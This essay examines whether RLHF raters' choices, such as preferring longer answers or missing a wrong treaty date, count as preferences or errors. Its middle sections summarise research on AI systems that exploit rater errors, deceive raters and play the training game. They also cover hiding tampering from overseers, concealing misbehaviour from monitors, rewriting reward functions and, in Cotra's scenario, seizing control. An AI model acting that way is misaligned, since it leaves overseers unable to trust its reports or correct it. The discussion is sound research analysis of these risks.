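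Paul Boghossian's related objection in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) is that it is hard to describe the conditions under which people make no mistakes without already relying on what they mean. For a treaty's date, we can get close enough in practice, because "look at the signed copy" describes a check without naming the year it should produce. It is harder to describe a check for the right length of an answer that doesn't already favor long or short ones.

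### What could break the tie

Developers have several ways to decide between the preference hypothesis and the bias hypothesis, but each relies on a standard from outside the comparisons.

An expert can check what an answer says about the treaty against the historical record, but an expert who judges whether an answer is too long is just another rater, with their own v and b. A gardener can say whether an extra paragraph about tomatoes contains anything useful, but not how much a beginner should be willing to read.

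Testing for bias by giving raters more time treats their unhurried choices as the standard. Suppose their leaning toward longer answers falls from 0.3 to 0.1 when they have ten minutes instead of two. The drop of 0.2 could be bias that the extra time removed, since Horter and colleagues cite evidence that people are more prone to cognitive biases under time pressure. But the extra time may also have changed what raters wanted, because someone who has to study a padded answer for ten minutes may find it more annoying than a user who skims it. The remaining 0.1 could also be either a preference or a bias.

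The developer could instead ask raters what matters to them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares people's stated priorities with what they rewarded. It uses PRISM, a 2023 dataset in which 1,396 people scored the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. They then talked with AI models and rated up to four answers to each opening prompt on a 100-point scale.

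The survey hadn't asked about length, but length had the strongest association with the ratings. With other measured features equal, an answer one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher. Participants' relative priorities didn't predict how much they rewarded length, but their specific requests did: they rewarded it less if they had asked for shorter answers in other conversations, and more if they had asked for longer ones. This was also true when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations.

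Some of the variation between raters therefore seems to reflect what they want. This doesn't establish that the average leaning is a preference, although it is plausible that raters in this dataset wanted more detail. The median answer was only 57 words long, and the researchers' software detected requests for longer answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%. The software caught only about a fifth of such requests, so the true figures are probably higher.

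Broad priorities can be hard to apply even when people state them sincerely. PRISM participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. Those who valued factuality had good reason to reward longer answers if they were more factual, but otherwise length misled them by their own standard. Chen and colleagues couldn't tell which happened because they had no independent check of accuracy. Participants' reasons for their choices don't help much either, because these closely matched how they perceived an answer but were only weakly related to its length. A rater swayed by length might honestly say that they chose an answer for its accuracy.

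A more demanding standard is what raters would endorse on reflection. In Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AI safety, Shah, Irpan and colleagues observe that biases sometimes lead people to decisions they wouldn't endorse after more thought. They aim for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the AI's reasons for its answer and could reflect without limit. By this standard, raters' tendency to favor longer answers is a bias if they would reject it after thinking it through. Horter and colleagues similarly assume that people have true preferences that a bias can hide.

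Nobody can reflect without limit, so developers have to approximate the result. Shah, Irpan and colleagues describe one method, debate, in which two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's answers for a human judge. Experiments with debate have had mixed results.

Reflection may not lead everyone to the same conclusion, either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that how people assess their own values changes with details as minor as the order of the questions. They also cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, in which participants disagreed about which choices were rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A rater who chose long answers might approve of those choices if a researcher describes the answers as thorough, but regret them if the researcher calls the answers padded. Reflection is most useful as a standard when people reach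 the same conclusion however the question is put.

If the developer's instructions are specific about length, they can settle whether a rater's choice is an error, even if we don't know why the rater made it. Suppose the instructions tell raters to choose the shorter of two equally informative answers. A rater who chooses the longer one has made an error, whether they put their own preference for length above the instructions or were misled by length and misapplied the instructions. Whether instructions should override what raters value is a separate question.

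### Why factual errors are easier to settle than style

A wrong treaty year is usually an error by all of these standards. The historical record contradicts the answer, raters with enough time could look up the correct year, and hardly anyone would defend the wrong one on reflection. PRISM participants rated the importance of factuality at 89 out of 100 on average, and developers don't ask for false dates.

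Calling the raters' choice a mistake still assumes that they don't value false dates for their own sake, which hardly anyone disputes. This assumption sets v to zero for factual errors. Once v is fixed, the comparisons determine b, as long as the developer has accounted for the answers' other qualities.

Horter and colleagues tested their method on questions where the right answer was similarly clear. An AI judge estimates how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and the method gives suspect choices less weight in training. One example is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which can't be more likely because everyone it describes is also a bank teller.

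The researchers simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Models trained with the method chose biased answers less often than models trained without it. The researchers used 20 labeled examples of each type of bias to correct the AI judge when it consistently mistook the unbiased answer for the biased one. To label such examples for answer length, someone would first have to decide which choices count as biased.

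Some questions about length have factual answers. A developer can check whether the extra words add information, or whether users find what they need faster without them. But suppose the extra 250 words in an answer about tomatoes contain one minor fact. Raters may still choose that answer after ten minutes' thought, while an editor would cut the extra words and the developer has asked for brevity in its instructions. They can all agree on what the answer contains and how long it takes to read, and still disagree about whether the fact is worth the extra reading.

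## Whether a more capable model learns the intended rule or the raters' errors

A reward model that gets better at predicting raters' choices also gets better at predicting their mistakes. A more capable model may well detect a wrong date in a confidently worded answer, but developers train it to predict which answer raters chose, and raters sometimes chose the answer with the wrong date.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky treats this problem as fatal in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone.

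### Yudkowsky's argument

Item 20 of the list can be laid out in four steps:

1. Raters make regular, predictable errors.
2. The best predictor of their ratings therefore predicts those errors too.
3. A system that maximizes predicted ratings seeks out the cases where raters err.
4. Perfectly maximizing the ratings would kill the people who give them.

The conclusion that the system would kill people depends on item 18, where Yudkowsky points out that a system can also earn high ratings by deceiving, corrupting or replacing its raters.

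There is good evidence that raters make predictable errors, such as missing more mistakes in assertive texts. That the best predictor includes the errors is close to a matter of arithmetic. Suppose raters make 1,000 comparisons between a correct answer and a wrong one. In 900 of them the mistake is easy to spot, and raters choose the correct answer 90% of the time. In the other 100 the wrong answer is misleading, and they choose the correct one only 40% of the time. Here is how well two rules predict their choices:

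| Prediction rule | Easy pairs | Misleading pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters choose the correct answer | 810 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 85% |
| Raters choose the correct answer unless the wrong one is misleading | 810 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 87% |

Two percentage points are enough to decide which rule training favors. If the simpler rule gives the correct answer an 85% chance in every pair, and the rule that includes the errors gives it 90% in easy pairs and 40% in misleading ones, the recorded choices are about 2 × 10²⁷ times as probable under the second rule. A more capable reward model can tell which pairs are misleading, while a weak one might not be able to, so in this respect capability makes the problem worse.

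The evidence is weaker on whether a system would seek out raters' errors. Training can greatly strengthen a preference for a wrong answer, as in the treaty example, but that chatbot only answers the question it is given. It doesn't look for questions that raters judge badly or plan how to mislead them. The claim about killing raters concerns a system that is far better at doing such things than people are at stopping it, and experiments on length or tone can't test that claim.

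Yudkowsky's argument in item 20 is about what would happen if developers got a model to maximize ratings. He doesn't claim that ordinary training produces a perfect maximizer. In item 16 he argues that training a model hard on an exact objective doesn't make it pursue that objective, just as evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making this their aim. He also expects disaster if developers fail to make a model maximize ratings, because it would be pursuing something nobody chose.

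The argument also requires someone to treat the raters' errors as unintended. Item 20 calls the learned function unfaithful "from our external standpoint", compared with what people had hoped to teach. If the ratings themselves are the standard, a reward model that learned the second rule in the table has made no mistake.

The view that ratings define the intended behavior is hard to hold consistently. A system that replaced its raters with people who approve of everything would also be doing what raters reward, but hardly anyone would say that its developer intended this. Someone who holds this view therefore has to say which ratings count. If they exclude ratings from people the system misled, they can't count misleading wrong answers as intended, although they could still count a preference for long answers as intended.

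### Reporting the truth or what a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), describes a related problem that arises even if everyone agrees on the right answer. In its example, an AI guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a security camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the predicted footage. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the footage looks fine. To predict that footage correctly, the AI must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

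The researchers want to train a "reporter" that uses this information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They consider training it on cases simple enough for people to answer with confidence. Two very different reporters could do well:

- A direct translator puts what the AI has worked out about the room into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe.

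The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. If a thief tampers with the camera watching a diamond too cleverly for people to notice, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. A chatbot that worked like a human simulator would give the year that raters believe a treaty was signed, even if it had the information to give the correct year.

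If people make any mistakes in the training cases, the human simulator fits their answers better because it copies the mistakes. If they make none, the two reporters fit equally well, and which one the developer gets depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions before others that fit equally well.

Christiano and colleagues consider this second difficulty the more fundamental one. They contrast their focus with Yudkowsky's, since he had argued in an earlier discussion that the best possible predictor of a person's labels will always include a model of the person. They think developers have several promising ways to deal with labeling errors:

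- The developer can penalize an answer only if a person is confident that it is clearly worse than an alternative.
- An AI critic can point out how the person might be wrong, so that they withhold judgment when they should.
- The developer can recheck or discard the few examples that do most to push the reporter toward simulating people.

They also work out how careful people would have to be. If the reporter needs 10,000 training examples, the error rate must be well below one in 10,000. Getting a billion examples without a mistake would require a rate of about one in a billion, and they think even that might be possible with enough care. Ordinary ratings contain far more errors than this. Jain and colleagues' unaided raters misjudged about a quarter of the sentences they checked. But those raters had to judge every sentence they were given, while the proposal lets people skip any question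 they are unsure about.

Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method fails, even an unlikely one, because they want a method for which nobody can find such a case. The diamond example therefore doesn't establish that training usually produces a human simulator.

### Why honesty might earn less reward

The next year, Cotra (2022) went further and argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* that training would actively favor dishonesty in a sufficiently capable model. Cotra imagines a company that uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, until it can do scientific research by itself. Alex understands that it is in training and knows a great deal about how its raters think.

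Alex can earn the most reward by being honest when raters judge correctly, but it can earn more by telling them what they already believe when they are wrong. Cotra calls the strategy of doing whichever earns more reward "playing the training game". It never earns less than honesty, and it earns more whenever honesty and approval conflict. Her example is an AI trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would get more reward for hiding a discovery that the Earth goes around the Sun than for reporting it.

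Better raters would catch more lies, but Alex would still benefit from any they missed. Honesty could at best earn as much reward as selective dishonesty, and only if the training data contained no case in which Alex could see that dishonesty would earn more.

Cotra doesn't think the resulting white lies and flattery would be catastrophic in themselves, since people do much the same to their employers. The danger comes later in her story, when the company uses many copies of Alex to do research so fast that people can no longer follow it. Alex would then get more reward by seizing control of it than by pleasing the people who give it.

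Her prediction of a takeover assumes that AI companies keep building the most powerful models they can, that training on human feedback keeps working as models grow, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She adopts the first and last assumptions to see what would happen without special efforts at prevention, not because she believes them. She says she isn't confident in the conclusion even if all three hold.

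The comparison between honesty and approval-seeking needs fewer assumptions than the takeover scenario, but its weakness is that it ranks complete strategies by their total reward, while training changes a model gradually by reinforcing what it does. Suppose honesty earns Alex less reward on one prompt in a thousand. Training might make Alex dishonest about the subject of those prompts without giving it a general policy of pleasing raters, or might end before the difference had much effect. In reply to a similar argument, Cotra says it would be risky to count on a training method being powerful enough to produce Alex but weak enough to leave it honest when dishonesty consistently earns more reward.

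### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that rewarding a model's behavior in training doesn't necessarily make the model want reward. If a developer rewards a robot for putting away trash, the reward strengthens whatever led the robot to recognize trash, go to it and put it away. The robot may end up disposed to clean without caring about the reward.

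If Turner's argument is right, rewarding confident answers could give a chatbot a habit of sounding confident without giving it any interest in approval. It would then have no reason to invent new ways of fooling people when its situation changed, though its habit would still mislead users. Turner's argument therefore counters the prediction that a model would manipulate or kill its raters for reward, but not the more modest claim that it would learn their errors.

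Turner makes a similar distinction in a later essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. He separates "reward optimization", in which a model tries to increase its reward for its own sake, from "specification gaming", in which it finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test results into a program instead of solving the problem. He says that current models often engage in specification gaming and that this doesn't contradict his 2022 claims. A commenter on the essay's forum copy doubted that the distinction is natural, because some cases seem to fit both definitions.

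As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude step by step toward rewriting its own reward function. By his account, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against one way of pursuing reward, but a model could seek raters' approval, as Cotra describes, without touching any code. Turner acknowledges that there is no experimental data on reward optimization that doesn't involve tampering, because different motives can produce the same behavior. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" in its reasoning may only be trying to do the task well.

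Other people reject Turner's general claim. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. Another argument, much like Cotra's, is that once a model understands its situation, choosing whatever it expects people to reward will earn more reward than trying to do the task, so training should gradually favor models that choose this way. But a model that already cares about the task may never try this, in which case training can't reinforce it.

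Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that a model wouldn't know about reward early in training and so couldn't learn to seek it. He concedes that this was wrong for language models, which have read about reward and reward-seeking AIs before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that standard training alone won't produce a model that reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can do only one.

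### What a model already knows from pretraining

Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, could also make the intended behavior easier to learn. By the time raters see its answers, a model has read many examples of people correcting false claims, apologizing for mistakes and following instructions, so it doesn't have to learn from comparisons what a true answer is. The ratings may only have to strengthen a disposition to give true answers, and the rule "raters choose the correct answer" already predicted 85% of raters' choices in the table above. If training stops before the model has learned the exceptions to that rule, the developer gets something close to the intended behavior.

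But a model also learns from the same text what people find persuasive, which mistakes they make and how they like to hear bad news. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter, a model trained to answer questions about what an AI knows, could reuse the AI's knowledge of people to simulate them. So pretraining makes both the intended rule and the rule that includes raters' errors easier to learn, and a large enough set of comparisons will still favor the rule that includes the errors.

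A model that can recognize a preference as an error can still cater to it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately built such a model in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed errors in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents and that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

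The documents presented these preferences as flaws in reward models, so the model had the information to tell what developers would reject, but it used that information to work out what would score well. Its behavior is hard to explain as a set of separate habits, because it also acted on preferences the researchers hadn't reinforced. The model had apparently learned something more general, close to "do whatever reward models like". This makes it more plausible that a model can learn to play Cotra's training game.

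The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would lead to this. Marks and colleagues supplied a catalog of errors and trained the model to act on it, whereas a developer normally tries to discourage such behavior. The training data of ordinary models probably includes real papers about reward models that favor length or flattery, but the models may not connect those papers with their own training. The experiment also concerned the supposed preferences of reward models, and a model might treat misleading a person differently from adding chocolate to a recipe.

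### Whether oversight can keep up

The most direct answers to item 20 came from *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), in which eight members of the team gave their views on each of Yudkowsky's items. One mostly agreed that raters make systematic errors but called the item misleading, because a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model can't easily exploit the errors that remain. Another agreed with the statement but was unsure whether developers could build enough self-correction into the parts of human feedback that matter most. According to the survey, people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much risk it implied.

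People need help from other AIs to make oversight smarter than the model. In DeepMind's later paper, Shah and colleagues say they don't rely purely on human overseers for sufficiently powerful systems. AI helpers could catch errors that no person would notice, but they could also add new ones, since the AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favored agreeable answers more than people did. The helpers' mistakes would have to be different from the raters', and the model would have to be unable to learn to exploit them too.

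Developers can also correct errors as they find them. Shah and colleagues expect AI capabilities to improve without large, sudden jumps relative to the effort and computing power used, which would let developers discover a flawed assumption in one model before building a much stronger one. Yudkowsky expects rapid gains that could break many safeguards at once, and argues that the first serious failure of a sufficiently dangerous system would leave nobody alive to correct it. Excessive length and flattery are easy to correct by comparison, because people can notice these errors and would survive them.

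Correction is less reliable when a model can learn to hide an error. Cotra argues that punishing Alex whenever the company catches it misbehaving would also teach it to avoid getting caught. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest that developers may want to avoid training a model against its monitor, since the model could learn to conceal the bad behavior instead of giving it up.

Rohin Shah, the paper's lead author, nevertheless told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. He finds the arguments suggestive enough to justify a significant effort to prevent this. One can agree with him and still expect a capable model to learn its raters' errors, because a chatbot can repeat a popular misconception without having a dangerous goal.

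## Whether raters carry out the developer's intent or help set it

Whether a rater's choice is an error depends partly on what the developer hired the rater to do. A rater hired to apply the developer's standards makes a mistake by picking a longer answer than the developer wants, but the same choice may be a legitimate contribution if the rater was hired to help set those standards.

### Coyne's three models

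Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can have.

In the extension model, raters apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. They should choose as they think the developer would, and the developer has no reason to keep a rating it disagrees with.

In the evidence model, raters tell the developer something it doesn't already know. This may be a fact about the world, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a fact about people, such as whether a community finds a word offensive. The developer can't simply ignore a rating it disagrees with, because the rating is a reason to think the developer is wrong.

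In the authority model, the developer has a reason to follow raters' choices because of who the raters are, even if it thinks they chose badly. Coyne compares these raters to a small legislature. A lone contractor lacks this authority, because raters have it only as a random or representative sample of the public, and probably only if the developer has agreed to be bound by their choices.

Each model calls for a different way of running the ratings:

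| Model | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | Which answer best fits company policy | Against the developer's own labels or other raters | Usually by majority |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Whether the answer is true, given what they know | Against other raters | Usually by majority |
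| Evidence about people's views | A representative group, or people who know its views well | Whether most people would find the answer offensive | Not by agreement, because people's views really differ | By recording the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Whether the chatbot should be able to give this answer | Not by agreement, for the same reason | By whatever rule is fair, perhaps majority rule |

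Coyne argues that a developer can't combine extension with authority. Raters have authority only if they represent the public independently of the developer. Extension requires the developer to select raters who agree with it, train them on its own examples and overrule them when they differ, and each of these steps makes them less independent. If a developer removes every rater who likes long answers, the remaining raters' votes for short answers are not evidence of what the public wants.

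This rules out combining the two models for the same judgment, but a developer could still use them for different judgments. Coyne recommends separate rating processes for separate qualities, so that a company might set its chatbot's tone itself and let a representative panel decide how the chatbot handles political controversies.

Other combinations are easier to defend. Extension and evidence usually compete, but they fit together if the developer wants true answers. The developer should then choose raters who know the subject rather than raters who think like its staff. Evidence and authority can also go together, as they do in a jury. People accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

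### Applying the models to three rater tendencies

Coyne leaves open whether his models help to explain sycophancy and other biases. The verdicts in this table extend his framework to three tendencies and are not his own:

| Model | Missing a factual error | Preferring confident wording | Preferring length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Mistake, if the developer wants true answers | Mistake, if the developer wants confidence to match accuracy | Mistake, if the developer wants shorter answers |
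| Evidence about facts | Mistake | Mistake, if the wording makes a false answer seem true | Mistake, if raters take length as a sign of accuracy |
| Evidence about people's views | Shows only what people like when they don't know about the error | Accurate, if users have the same taste | Accurate, if users have the same taste |
| Authority | Not a decision in favor of false answers | Possibly binding as a choice of tone, but not as a judgment of accuracy | Possibly binding |

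The authority model doesn't protect a missed error in the way that a law remains binding even if the legislature passed it because of a false belief. Authority over a chatbot's behavior doesn't include authority over when a treaty was signed, and a rater who overlooked the wrong year never decided that the chatbot should give it. One of Coyne's own examples suggests a similar limit. He would give raters authority over whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer, but he accepts that there is a fact about who won.

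Confident wording is partly a matter of style. Coyne would mostly leave style to the developer, because no tone is objectively correct and a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people. But the choice between "I think it was 1648" and "It was 1648" also indicates how far the user should trust the date. A developer can check whether a chatbot's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Raters who reward confidence regardless of accuracy may be reporting their taste correctly, but their ratings are poor evidence about which answers deserve confidence.

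Raters' preference for long answers is the most plausible candidate for binding the developer, but Coyne's reasons for leaving tone to the developer seem to apply to length too, perhaps with the developer using some evidence about what customers like. Someone who thinks this preference is binding would have to explain why the public should decide how long a company's answers are. They would also need raters who represent the public, which the best-known early projects didn't have.

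### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked of their raters

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as an example of extension, largely because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In the original paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), that statement is second on a list. The first item is the preferences of the raters, "who directly produce the data", and the third is what OpenAI's customers seem to value, judging by their prompts. The researchers add that they aren't claiming any of these groups is the right source of preferences. OpenAI also credits both raters and researchers on its web page about the model.

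The researchers' hiring process fits the extension model better. Candidates ranked answers and flagged sensitive content, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels on each task. They hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) presents this kind of screening as a remedy for the low-quality feedback that results when raters' intentions don't match researchers'. Screening makes sense if raters are supposed to stand in for researchers, but if they are supposed to supply evidence or exercise authority, the mismatch may be the most useful part of the data.

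Screening raters for agreement with the researchers doesn't reliably remove a bias either. A rater can agree with them on 75% of pairs and lean toward the longer answer in all the rest. If the researchers share the bias, screening will favor raters who have it.

OpenAI's instructions also didn't fully express what its researchers wanted. While collecting training data, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness. In the final evaluations, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were "what we really care about". They said that doing so in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to later work. A rater who chose a useful answer with a false detail over a less useful but accurate one may therefore have followed the training instructions, even though the researchers would have preferred the accurate answer.

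Raters can also produce results the developer doesn't want by following its instructions. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a fairly clear answer. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it listed several possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would most likely explode. The researchers suspected that this came partly from their instruction to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. If they were right, the raters did what the developer asked, and the reward model learned to favor hedging that the developer considered a mistake.

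The instructions were clearer about length. Those for the final evaluations listed avoiding "overly long or rambling answers" as part of being helpful, so a rater who rewarded padding in those evaluations was violating the instructions.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a looser approach at Anthropic. The researchers chose raters mainly for the quality of their writing and conversation, expecting good writers to be good judges too. They didn't screen for agreement, and later found that raters and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking, though about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data when they were vetting raters.

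Coyne classes this project under the evidence model. He criticizes Anthropic for keeping a Slack channel to discuss hard cases with raters, since this would mix the researchers' judgment into the evidence. But Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and let raters report problems, and neither use would necessarily affect the ratings.

Anthropic limited what its raters could count as helpful, telling them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. But it didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Rewarding a false claim was an error under these instructions, although Anthropic could hardly blame raters for skipping checks it hadn't expected them to make.

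Bai and colleagues say that their goal was to test training techniques and that they had avoided the question of what to expect from deployed models, so the freedom that raters did have shouldn't be read as a decision about how Anthropic's products should behave. They thought researchers shouldn't answer that question alone, and suggested that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise might produce the comparisons instead.

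Later in 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* used human ratings only for helpfulness. For harmlessness, an AI judge applied principles that the researchers had written. In Coyne's terms, writing the principles extends the developer's judgment, while the AI's reading of them draws on views it absorbed from human text. Anthropic thus took more control over what "harmless" meant but still relied on raters for the meaning of "helpful".

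More recent descriptions of raters' work also differ in how much they reveal. 404 Media reported on OpenAI's instructions against an overly agreeable ChatGPT. Raters who follow them are extending the company's intent, since it has already decided what it wants. The phrase "preference selection" in Anthropic's September 2026 system card could mean that raters choose the answers they like or the ones they think Anthropic would like.

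### The case for raters as co-authors

Raters arguably help set the intended behavior. The developer's instructions leave gaps, raters fill them with their own judgment, and the developer trains a model on their ratings and releases it. On questions the instructions left open, the developer may have had no intention apart from what the raters chose.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) explains why the gaps are unavoidable. In one example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A good answer should be accurate, refer the user to an expert and avoid causing anxiety. But an answer that lists every possible illness will frighten people, and one that only reassures them may be wrong. Raters who agree on all three principles can choose different answers because they rank the principles differently. The paper calls this latitude "alignment discretion"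 and compares it to the discretion of judges, who must weigh principles when the law doesn't settle a case.

Developers can't easily close the gaps by writing longer instructions. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, warn that overly rigid rules make it hard to capture the everyday understanding people bring to a task. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful for intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalize. Developers would need raters much less if they could write down exactly what makes an answer helpful.

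Developers sometimes explicitly ask raters for their own preferences. OpenAI's evaluation instructions for InstructGPT told raters to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from an assistant trying to help them. A rater who prefers an answer with two extra facts about tomatoes has followed the instructions. If the developer later calls that choice an error, it is applying a standard it hadn't given the rater.

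Raters differ from judges in ways that weaken the argument. Judges usually explain their decisions, other courts can overturn them, and precedents develop slowly. A rater's choice between two responses comes with no reasons, and training can copy its effects into millions of conversations before anyone reviews them. Buyl and colleagues studied two sets of safety comparisons, including Anthropic's, and concluded that raters often used their discretion arbitrarily. It is hard to see how a choice that reflects no principle helps write the standard. But a choice that looks arbitrary might follow a principle that the researchers didn't test.

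### Delegating a judgment without endorsing every mistake

The obvious reply to the co-author argument is that a developer can delegate a judgment to raters without endorsing every mistake they make. A restaurant owner who lets the cook choose the menu has accepted that it may include dishes she wouldn't have chosen, but she hasn't agreed to serve spoiled fish.

By this reasoning, raters help set the intended behavior only where the developer left the choice to them. If the developer asked only for "helpful" answers, raters can decide that longer ones are better, but not if the developer asked for brevity. No developer leaves it to raters to decide when a treaty was signed, so rewarding a wrong date doesn't help set the intended behavior in either case. Where it is unclear what the developer left to raters, as it often is for confident wording, the developer's intention may be unclear too.

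Releasing a model doesn't mean the developer intended all of its behavior. OpenAI already had customers using InstructGPT models when its researchers listed excessive hedging among the model's "simple mistakes". The company knew about the flaw and is responsible for releasing a model that had it, but it evidently didn't want the model to hedge so much.

Even when a choice is within the limits, training may produce behavior that goes well beyond anything raters chose. It can turn a 60% preference for longer answers into long answers almost every time. Elections also give the whole office to a candidate with 60% of the vote, as a defender of the co-author argument could point out, but voters know that they are filling one office. A rater who compares two answers about tomatoes may not know that the choice will affect the length of answers about everything else.

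A developer could avoid some of this uncertainty by finding out what rules its raters seem to follow before it trains on their choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this. A language model proposes rules that could explain each comparison, such as "select the more polite output". The method then groups similar rules, tests one from each group on the comparisons, and keeps those that best predict what people chose.

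Findeis and colleagues tested whether the rules captured information about the data and not only the language model's biases. They reversed a set of human choices, so that the worse answer counted as the winner. Without the rules, an AI judge's choices matched 27% of the reversed choices. With rules extracted from 65 reversed comparisons, they matched 66% of the choices in a separate set.

If such a list included "choose the longer answer", the developer could openly accept or reject the rule. Accepting it would make the co-author argument much stronger, because the developer would have knowingly adopted what the raters contributed. But Findeis and colleagues note that different lists can summarize the same choices. "Choose the more detailed answer" might fit almost as well, and a developer could approve that rule without realizing it had also approved padding.

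### Who is responsible for raters' choices

The evidence and authority models give a developer some excuse for not correcting a rating, because it can say it trusted people who knew better or had a right to decide. Coyne worries that developers will use this excuse while keeping the control they have under the extension model. He calls this "responsibility laundering", because responsibility for harm seems to pass to the raters although the developer keeps most of it. Buyl and colleagues have a related worry about "alignment-washing", in which the training process creates a false impression that a model meets ethical standards.

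A company that receives complaints about a flattering chatbot can't shift responsibility onto its raters, even if people did prefer the chatbot's answers. The company, not the raters, chose who would compare the answers, wrote the instructions, decided how long raters had for each comparison and set the strength of the training.

Calling the flattery a rater error can also shift responsibility onto raters. A rater who misses a factual error for lack of time, as on the project that Bianet's contractor described, has still made a mistake, but the fault lies mostly with the client. Bai and colleagues treat their raters' failure to catch subtle errors as a limit of human feedback rather than the raters' fault, and suggest using other methods to train models to be honest.

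Coyne thinks the extension model may have the advantage of keeping responsibility with the developer, so that somebody answers for the harm a chatbot does. But the developer could stay responsible under the other models too. A company could agree to follow a representative panel's decision about political topics and still accept liability for the consequences, since it chose to set up the panel and release the chatbot.

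### Disagreement among raters and biases they share

Disagreement among raters is a different problem from a bias they share, but the two can produce ratings that look the same. Suppose 60% of raters in one pool always choose the longer answer and 40% always choose the shorter one. In another pool, every rater chooses the longer answer 60% of the time. If one person judges each pair, as was usual for InstructGPT, raters in both pools will choose the longer answer in about 60% of comparisons, and the reward model will learn the same gap of about 0.41 between the rewards for longer and shorter answers.

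Adding a second rater to each pair wouldn't distinguish the pools, because two raters picked at random would agree 52% of the time in either one (0.6² + 0.4²). The developer would have to track individual raters across many pairs to see that people in the first pool never change their preference and people in the second often do.

In the first pool, the developer has to decide whose taste should count. Choosing the majority's would ignore 40% of people. Coyne calls this "majoritarian collapse" when it wrongly overrides a minority. OpenAI's researchers suggested training models that can adapt to different groups, and a chatbot could let users set the length of its answers. None of this would help with the second pool, where the raters all lean the same way. The developer has to find out whether those raters value length or are misled by it.

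Kraus and Kroll recommend treating disagreement differently depending on the question. If people count how often the name Susan appears in a document and get different totals, somebody has miscounted. If they disagree about whether a sentence is sexist, they may be drawing on different experiences, and the developer should keep a record of the split. When raters disagree about a treaty's date, at least one of them has made a mistake, as with the count. Disagreement about how long an answer should be is usually more like disagreement about sexism, though some of it may come from carelessness.

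High agreement also doesn't show that the ratings are right. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programs by how violent they were. They concentrated on getting raters to agree and succeeded, but their categories put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of comic home movies, in the same class as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result few viewers would accept.

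This is a problem for Coyne's advice to check raters against each other on factual questions and usually follow the majority. He cites Condorcet's jury theorem in support, but cautions that more raters may not always make the evidence stronger. As the voting example showed, adding raters makes it weaker when most of them fall for the same wrong answer. A developer could instead compare some of the ratings with reliable documents. This would still fit the evidence model, because the ratings would be checked against the documents and not the developer's opinion.

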